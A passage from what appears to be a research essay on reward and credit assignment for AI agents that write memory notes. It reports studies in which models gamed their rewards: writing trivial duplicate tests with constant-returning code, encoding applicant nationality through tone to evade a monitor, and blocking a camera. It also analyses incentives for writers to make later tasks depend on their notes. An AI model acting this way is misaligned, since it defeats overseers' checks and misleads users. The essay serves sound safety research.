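Mixing in the outcome reward weakens this incentive but may not remove it. With the same weights from Jia and colleagues, and the plain difference in success as the credit, entry A is worth 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 = 4.9, and entry B is worth 5 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.3. Writing nothing is worth 2.5, and the worse shorthand is worth 3.2.

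None of this could happen in Jia and colleagues' experiments, because they used recorded conversations. The agreement they found between entry credit and replay is therefore no evidence either way about an assistant whose notes shape the code, documents or habits it encounters in later sessions.

### Fixing the tasks in advance

The fixed-task comparison is a simple case of an idea from AI safety. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use "delicate" for parts of an environment that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political views. An action can affect the reward along several causal paths, and a path-specific objective leaves out those that run through the delicate part. It scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

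For a memory writer, the delicate part would be the later tasks, and the default action would be to write nothing. The objective is then *G*(*e*, *x*(∅)), which ranks entries in the same order as the fixed-task credit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent optimal for such an objective has no incentive to control the delicate part, because doing so could not improve the agent's score.

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path because its score assumes that the person stays put. In a second version, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It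 then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

The second version shows that fixing tasks in advance need not make the writer ignore changes in its work. If the assistant's human colleagues had introduced the shorthand, it would already be part of *x*(∅). A note explaining it would then earn 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, since the writer is denied credit only for creating the need for the note.

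This protection depends on how the training algorithm adds up credits. Suppose one write introduces the shorthand and the next explains it. The explanation earns 0.6 because the shorthand already exists. If the algorithm credits each write with everything earned from then until the episode ends, as Jia and colleagues' does, the first write also receives that 0.6, and the agent again benefits from creating the need for an explanation. To prevent this, a developer would have to fix the tasks before the first write or stop the second write's credit from also going to the first.

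Someone also has to draw the causal diagram and decide which parts of it are delicate. For example, they have to decide whether the README is a change to later tasks, which should earn nothing, or just good work. Farquhar and colleagues call the general choice a complicated ethical decision.

The quantity is also hard to measure. They say no experiment can identify it, except for effects over a single step, because one would have to run sessions in which the entry exists but the tasks have developed as if it did not. A simulator can do this under extra assumptions. Otherwise they suggest approximations, such as using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing it in its present state. A fixed list of test questions is an example of freezing. It works for a benchmark, but a deployed assistant's tasks change, and after a few months the credit might measure how useful an entry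 is for tasks that nobody sets any more.

Finally, an agent may change something even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simulated recommendation system in which users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A memory writer could likewise fill a repository with its own conventions without being rewarded for it.

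### Predicting, steering and coordinating

Planning across sessions can mean several things, and the choice of comparison affects them differently.

**Predicting** later needs means, for example, storing the path of the deploy script because a deployment is likely to come up. Entry A is an example, and it earns 0.3 under every comparison. Fixing the tasks in advance makes no difference here, because the writer still has to guess what they are when it writes.

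**Steering** means changing what later sessions must do. A full rerun rewards steering whenever it improves the final result, so the README note gets 0.3 and the shorthand gets 0.2. Deletion at reading time rewards steering only if it makes the entry more necessary. If tasks are fixed in advance, steering gets no credit. A developer who wants a writer to anticipate the future but not shape it has reason to prefer fixed tasks, but would lose notes like the one that led to the README.

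**Coordinating** means writing entries that work together. Suppose a task needs both the test setting and the path of the deploy script, and the writer stores them independently with probabilities *p* and *q*. The expected success rate is *pq*, so raising *p* by a small amount raises it by *q* times that amount. Both the outcome reward and leave-one-out credit produce this gradient on average. Leave-one-out credit does so because the setting gets a credit of 1 when the path is also in the store, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 otherwise.

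When each write is rewarded only with its own entry's credit, both entries need full credit for the gradient to be correct, even though the success is worth only 1. A Shapley value would give each entry 1/2, making the gradient towards storing the setting half as strong as it should be. Full credit for both would be too much if the algorithm added the two credits together.

Leave-one-out credit also inherits a weakness of the outcome reward. If the writer never stores the path, *q* is 0 and storing the setting earns nothing, so the writer can get stuck storing neither. *When Smoothness is Not Enough (2019)*, a paper on designing payoffs for distributed systems, studies the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. This measure is the same whether agents receive the overall result or their marginal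 contribution to it. Less noise may help a writer find good combinations sooner, but the writer can still get stuck in all the same places.

### Why Shapley credit can favour a duplicate

When later tasks are fixed, leave-one-out credit preserves the ranking of possible entries. Shapley credit can reverse that ranking even then, because it also counts what an entry would have added to memory stores the agent doesn't have.

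Here is another invented example. The store contains entry b, which alone gives a success rate of 0.6, and an empty store gives 0. The writer can now add either a duplicate of b, which leaves success at 0.6, or a complement, which is worthless alone but raises success to 0.8 together with b. For a new entry *n* in a store of two, the Shapley value is

$$\varphi_n = \tfrac12\,v(\{n\}) + \tfrac12\big[v(\{b,n\}) - v(\{b\})\big].$$

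Half of the credit depends on what the entry would achieve alone, whether or not the store already contains the same information.

| New entry | Success rate | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley credit | Shapley credit left for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Complement to b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A writer whose reward for each write is the Shapley value of the resulting entry would earn three times as much for the duplicate. It could also keep adding copies. With *k* copies in the store, each gets 0.6/*k*, so even with a penalty of 0.05 per entry, each new copy would earn more than its penalty until there were twelve.

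In Jia and colleagues' data, 34 percent of the writes by the model that supplied their training examples rephrased something already in the store. When labeling data for their critic, they group near-identical entries and give the credit to the earliest write. Later copies get a label of 0.15, compared with 0.3 for new information that no answer has cited. Favoring the earliest write deliberately violates the symmetry axiom, which would require equal credit for interchangeable entries.

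Marden and Wierman (2008), in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, analyse the same choice between credit rules for games in which players share a common welfare. In their main example, sensors choose which areas to watch, and a designer decides how to divide the resulting welfare among them. If each sensor receives its marginal contribution, the equivalent of leave-one-out credit, its payoff follows total welfare, as with difference rewards. If it receives its Shapley value, a change in its payoff matches the change in a different function, known as a potential:

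$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}\frac{d(T)}{|T|},$$

where *d*(*T*) is the dividend of a set *T*, the value that its members create only jointly.

In the duplicate example, Φ is 0.6 for b alone. Adding the duplicate raises it to 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6/2 = 0.9, while adding the complement raises it to 0.6 + 0.2/2 = 0.7. The increases of 0.3 and 0.1 are the Shapley credits of the new entries. If entries were players trying to raise their own Shapley credit, they would therefore move towards the store with the highest potential, which here is the one with the duplicate. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) generalises this link by characterising the same family of payoff rules both as weighted Shapley values and as weighted marginal contributions.

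Neither rule guarantees a good result in every game. Marden and Wierman show that suitable rules achieve at least half of the best possible welfare when contributions have diminishing returns, as when a sensor adds less if more sensors are already in place. Without such an assumption, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Memory entries often violate it. For example, the path of the deploy script adds more once the test setting is in the store. *Compensation Design* (2026) also finds that Shapley sharing may leave no stable arrangement when participants have private costs.

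### Adding up one writer's credits

Sensors in these games each care about their own payoff, but a memory store often has a single writer. If that writer receives the sum of the Shapley values of all its entries, the duplicate loses its appeal. The efficiency axiom gives

$$\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

The total credit is 0.6 with the duplicate and 0.8 with the complement. This total is the outcome reward minus the result for the empty store, so if the empty-store result is fixed, the incentive to plan is unchanged. But most of the original problem remains, because every write again receives the same number. If the store has changed the later tasks, the empty-store result is no longer fixed. A store containing only the shorthand note would earn 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the agent would be rewarded for making the store as a whole indispensable.

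Li and colleagues use the same identity to argue that Shapley rewards have the same expected gradient as the outcome reward. Their theorem pairs each action with its own Shapley value, but the proof replaces the separate values with their total. The proof therefore supports giving every action the total rather than its own share, and the duplicate example shows why the difference matters.

Adding up only the credits from the current write onwards is not enough. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards from that step onwards, since an action can't normally affect earlier rewards. With Shapley values, however, a later write can change the credit of an earlier entry. Adding the duplicate lowers b's credit from 0.6 to 0.3, but b belongs to an earlier write, so the loss does not count against the decision to add the duplicate. That decision still receives 0.3, compared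 with 0.1 for adding the complement.

### What the reward favours and what the model learns

These arguments all concern what a writer would do if training made it as good as possible at earning the reward, but a real model may come to pursue something else.

One writer might work out what later sessions will need, while another stores anything resembling a file path. If the training tasks happen to require file paths, both store the location of the deploy script and earn the same credit. No reward based on those results, whether entry-level credit or the outcome reward, can favour one writer over the other. The difference would show only in a project where other information matters more than file paths.

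A writer trained on recorded conversations cannot change later tasks, so its reward neither encourages nor discourages steering them. How the writer would behave with a live repository depends on how its habits generalise and on any aims it acquired in earlier training.

Farquhar and colleagues' result is also limited to agents that are optimal for the path-specific objective. They define an agent's influence as intentional if the agent has an incentive for it. This definition has the advantage of applying whatever goes on inside the agent, but for the same reason, we can't use it to determine what a particular trained model is trying to do.

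Incentives still matter despite this objection, because training pushes a model towards behaviour that earns more reward, and a reward for being needed is a poor training signal. But the algebra can't show whether a given writer plans, steers later tasks or merely follows a habit. Finding out requires observing what it writes when its notes can change later tasks.

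## Experiments on systems rewarded for effects on later steps

No published study appears to have trained the same memory writer with three different rewards (the outcome reward, entry-level credit and an immediate score) and tested whether each version plans across sessions. Jia and colleagues compared the first two, but only by accuracy on recorded conversations. Memory-R2 combines an immediate score with a delayed one in a single training run. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* uses only the task reward to teach agents to keep notes in ordinary files. It does so within one episode and leaves memory across episodes to future work. The closest comparison comes from research on reading long documents.

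### Four rewards for one writer

*Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) trains a writer that reads a scientific paper in chunks of 1,024 tokens and rewrites a memory of at most 256 tokens after each chunk. A frozen reader receives the memory and a chunk, and extracts methods, tasks, materials, metrics and the relations among them.

Let *F*<sub>*t*,*j*</sub> be the reader's score on chunk *j* when it has the memory as it stood after rewrite *t*. The gain from a rewrite is the difference it makes to its own chunk and all later ones, up to the last chunk *N*:

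$$\text{MG}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N}\big(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\big).$$

This resembles leave-one-out credit, except that the comparison puts the old memory in place of the new one instead of deleting an entry. The writer's reward for rewrite *t* is the sum of this gain and the gains from all later rewrites. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{k=t}^{N}\text{MG}_k = \sum_{k=t}^{N}F_{k,k} - \sum_{j=t}^{N}F_{t-1,j}.$$

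The first sum is the ordinary total of the reader's scores from this point on. The second depends only on the memory before the rewrite, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The earlier argument about subtraction applies here because the rest of the paper stays the same whatever the writer does.

Tang and colleagues compared four rewards:

| Reward | What a rewrite earns |
|---|---|
| Terminal | the final score for the document |
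| Factual | all the reader's scores from this rewrite on |
| Myopic | the gains from this and later rewrites, each counted only on its own chunk |
| Full | the gains from this and later rewrites, each counted on its own and all later chunks |

Only the full reward consistently produced a memory that was better than having no memory. The writer trained with this reward also kept some rewrites that lowered the immediate score but raised later ones. The factual and full rewards have the same expected gradient, so the full reward's advantage should come from lower noise. This supports the view that crediting individual writes can make long-range learning easier without changing its objective.

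The result for the myopic reward is harder to interpret, because this reward both ignores the future and penalizes early preparation. It adds up *F*<sub>*k*,*k*</sub> − *F*<sub>*k*−1,*k*</sub> over later rewrites, and the subtracted scores depend on what the writer stored earlier. Suppose an early note and a last-minute rewrite could each raise the score on chunk 3 from 0.5 to 0.8. If the writer makes the early note, the last rewrite adds nothing and the reward from chunk 3 is 0. If it waits, the reward is 0.3. The poor result therefore doesn't show how a plain immediate score would perform.

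With the full reward, F1 rose from 37.8 to 51.3 for entities and from 15.5 to 26.5 for relations, while the average memory shrank from 202 to 43 tokens. On website privacy policies, without further training, the trained writer beat the untrained one by only 0.8 and 1.6 points. The writer replaces one short text within one document, whereas an agent adds entries to a store over many sessions. The same algebra applies to such a store if its later tasks are fixed. The accuracy figures are weak evidence of planning, since a writer could do well by learning which kinds of fact tend to be useful later in scientific papers.

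### A memory that later losses cannot train

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, removed the influence of later results more cleanly. Their agent is a small neural network that sees at most its last 32 steps directly and carries everything earlier in a summary of four vectors. When the 32 places are full, the network rewrites the summary and clears the places. In normal training, errors at later steps send gradients back through every earlier rewrite. In one variant, they cut this path at each rewrite. The agent could still read its summary, but later errors no longer changed how it wrote the summary.

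They tested the variant on CountRecall, a task in which the agent is dealt 104 cards from four categories and must repeatedly say how many cards of a given category have appeared so far.

| Version | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Later losses reach the write | 98.9 |
| Later losses blocked | 91.4 |
| No memory between segments | 68.0 |

Blocking later losses raised the error rate nearly eightfold, from 1.1 to 8.6 percent (first two rows). The difference is 7.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.2 to 8.8, and the error rate rose in all three training runs. Blocking them still preserved about three quarters of the benefit of having a memory.

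The 91.4 percent result came from training with no separate loss for the writes, so it does not measure the effect of rewarding writes for their immediate merits. With the path cut, the parts of the network used only for writing seem to have had no training signal. The shared parts still learned from current decisions, and the agent learned to read whatever the summary happened to contain. This arrangement suits counting, because the agent needs the running totals for its present answers and can pass them on without extra work. The coding assistant's note about the deploy script, by contrast, was useless in the session that produced it. Blocking the training signal from later results could reduce performance much more for notes like that.

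A text store also differs in its reader and writer. The reader is often frozen during training and can't adapt to odd notes, but the writer starts out as a language model that can already take sensible ones. Wang and colleagues ran the blocked variant on only one task, but experiments on text stores still need such a control. A writer can leave useful notes without any reward for later results, so useful notes alone are not evidence that the reward taught the writer to plan.

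### Learners meant to be short-sighted

A learner may still act to influence the future even when its training algorithm blocks later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very simple learners, years before anyone trained language models to manage memory stores. Krueger and colleagues were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning about its users or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

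One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so only the present round's reward should count, and the agent should defect. It fails the test if it learns to cooperate. A second test applies the same structure to prediction. A deliberately bad guess about one number makes another easier to predict at the next step.

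REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, almost always passed. Agents often failed when the experimenters added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but this replacement favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was now increasing their reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures.

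Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, failed in three of five runs even without any such selection, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It failed because the agent mostly recorded a reward of 0 for cooperating during stretches of cooperation, and −0.5 for defecting during stretches of defection. Cooperation could therefore look as good as defection, although defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round.

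As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its investment. This brought the results of both tests close to those of the ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with a population of ten and replacement at every step. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed the users' interests more. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests with a language model that writes a text memory.

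Most of the memory writers discussed above learn through policy gradients, like the learner that passed. Systems that keep a running average of reward for each entry, such as MemRL, are more like the Q-learner, and the memory-reward trap is a related mistake. Developers can also add the outer selection without noticing. A team that trains several writers on an immediate score and keeps the one whose stores work best after a month has selected for later effects.

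Some memory training already does something like context swapping. In Jia and colleagues' system, all eight attempts at a session start from copies of one store, so no attempt gains an advantage from what it wrote earlier. Fei and colleagues also give all eight attempts the same starting store for each window of up to five chunks, but they use the store that scored best in the previous window. No credit passes back to earlier windows. Training can't go back and correct a mistake inherited this way, which Fei and colleagues accept because a deployed writer must also work with its own past mistakes.

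### Ten copies of an easy test

The *MONA* experiments of Farquhar and colleagues show what a language model can learn when later rewards reach an earlier step. In the programming task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen model scored each test for validity and correctness but, by design, not for how well the tests covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing.

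After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant.

MONA used the same scores but did not pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. Suppose correct but easy tests lead to a pass rate of 100 percent and thorough ones to 60 percent. Leaving aside small penalties for length and formatting, ordinary training gives the test-writing step 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough ones. MONA gives it 0.1 either way. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests, and this held over ten training runs for each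 method.

The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. Ordinary training taught it to cheat even without being told this. MONA removes only tricks that need two steps, so a model could still look at the tests and hard-code the expected answers.

Test suites, like memory entries, are texts that a model writes for its own later use. The equal scores of 0.1 also show why a memory writer would need the overseer's forecast. Without it, a useful note would score no higher than a useless one. In a small grid world, agents trained without a forecast needed a longer planning horizon to learn the task at all.

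### Coded summaries for a frozen reader

In a second task, which is closer to memory, the model summarises a loan application and then uses only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. The correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and, by construction, always matches the applicant's nationality. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary.

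Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the average above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced its score. MONA's model reached about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its score. The monitor may not have caused the model to convey nationality through tone, though, because it still did so in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded explicit mentions, and it never mentioned nationality outright.

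Leave-one-out credit would not have prevented this. Without a summary, the reader could only guess and would average about 0, so an honest summary would earn a credit of about 0.4 and a perfectly coded one would earn 1.

Freezing the reader doesn't solve the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a frozen model got when it made the loan decision from the summary. The writer was still optimising only an immediate score, but it learned to use tone to steer the frozen model. Crediting a memory entry through a frozen reader works in much the same way, since a later result determines the write's score. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that training can limit credit to one write and still not be myopic in the sense that matters for safety.

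A learned forecast can still be unsafe. For example, Jia and colleagues' critic learned from the results of deletion tests. If coded notes had helped in those tests, a good critic would predict that they would help again. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same worry about prediction markets, where traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to measure the downsides of using a learned overseer. Camera Dropbox is a grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera monitors it, but the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes.

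| Training | Blocks the camera (%) | Intended behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with ideal forecasts | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with the best learned forecasts | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The first two rows come from data the original team released. The learned version trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so its 11.9 percent probably reflects too little training more than the quality of the forecasts. The short training also makes the zero beside it weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it.

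### A direct test

The missing experiment needs a simulated repository that persists from one session to the next, so that notes can change later tasks. Five copies of the same starting writer would train on it with different scores:

| Version | Score for a write |
|---|---|
| Immediate | answers to questions about the session just finished |
| Forecast | an overseer's estimate of later usefulness, made before any later session |
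| Outcome | the average result of later sessions, the same for every write |
| Deletion | the later result with the entry minus the result without it |
| Fixed tasks | the same difference, on tasks that the writer could not have changed |

*Learning to Remember* (2026) already uses a reward like the third. Each memory session receives the average score on the later questions, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls. *MemCredit* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, describes a procedure that could be used for the fourth. It compares two runs that start from the same verified snapshot of the environment and differ only in whether one memory appears in the prompt, with the other memories kept in the same order. The fifth version uses the path-specific idea of scoring a write as if it had not changed later tasks.

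After training, the experimenters would freeze each writer and look for two kinds of behaviour. To test whether a writer predicts what will be needed later, they could tell it in half of the cases that nobody will work on the repository after today. A writer that stores the path of the deploy script because it expects a deployment should then store it less often, while one that stores every file path from habit should store it just as often. Some test projects should also need kinds of information that rarely mattered in training. Jia and colleagues' writer learned to build entries with many versions, which looks like preparation for later questions, but nobody has run a test of this kind to check.

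To test steering, the experimenters would let the writer work for several sessions, then empty the store and give the repository to a fresh agent. They would compare its success with that of an identical agent in a repository whose writer had stored nothing. If the fresh agent does worse, the writer has made the repository harder to use without its notes, as with the private shorthand for build scripts. If it does better, the writer has left improvements that work without the notes, such as a README file.

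If the argument from subtraction is right, the outcome and deletion versions should end up equally good at prediction, but the deletion version should learn faster and make the repository more dependent on its notes than the fixed-task version does. If the immediate version stores the deploy script as often as the others, and responds as much to news that the project is ending, the ability probably came from the original language model rather than from any of these rewards.

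Experimenters should not choose among the immediate version's training runs by their results in later sessions, since that would reintroduce the selection that stopped Krueger and colleagues' learners from being short-sighted. A memory version of their prisoner's dilemma, in which writing a note slightly lowers reward in the current session but raises it by more in the next, would test whether the training is as short-sighted as intended.

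To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between storing a fact 60 and 70 percent of the time, at the 5 percent significance level, each version needs about 350 test cases. Training runs also differ from one another, so each version would need several. Five runs for each of the five versions, 25 in total, would cost roughly $9,000 at the price of Jia and colleagues' runs on LoCoMo, about $370 each. Full coding sessions would cost considerably more than LoCoMo's questions about conversations.
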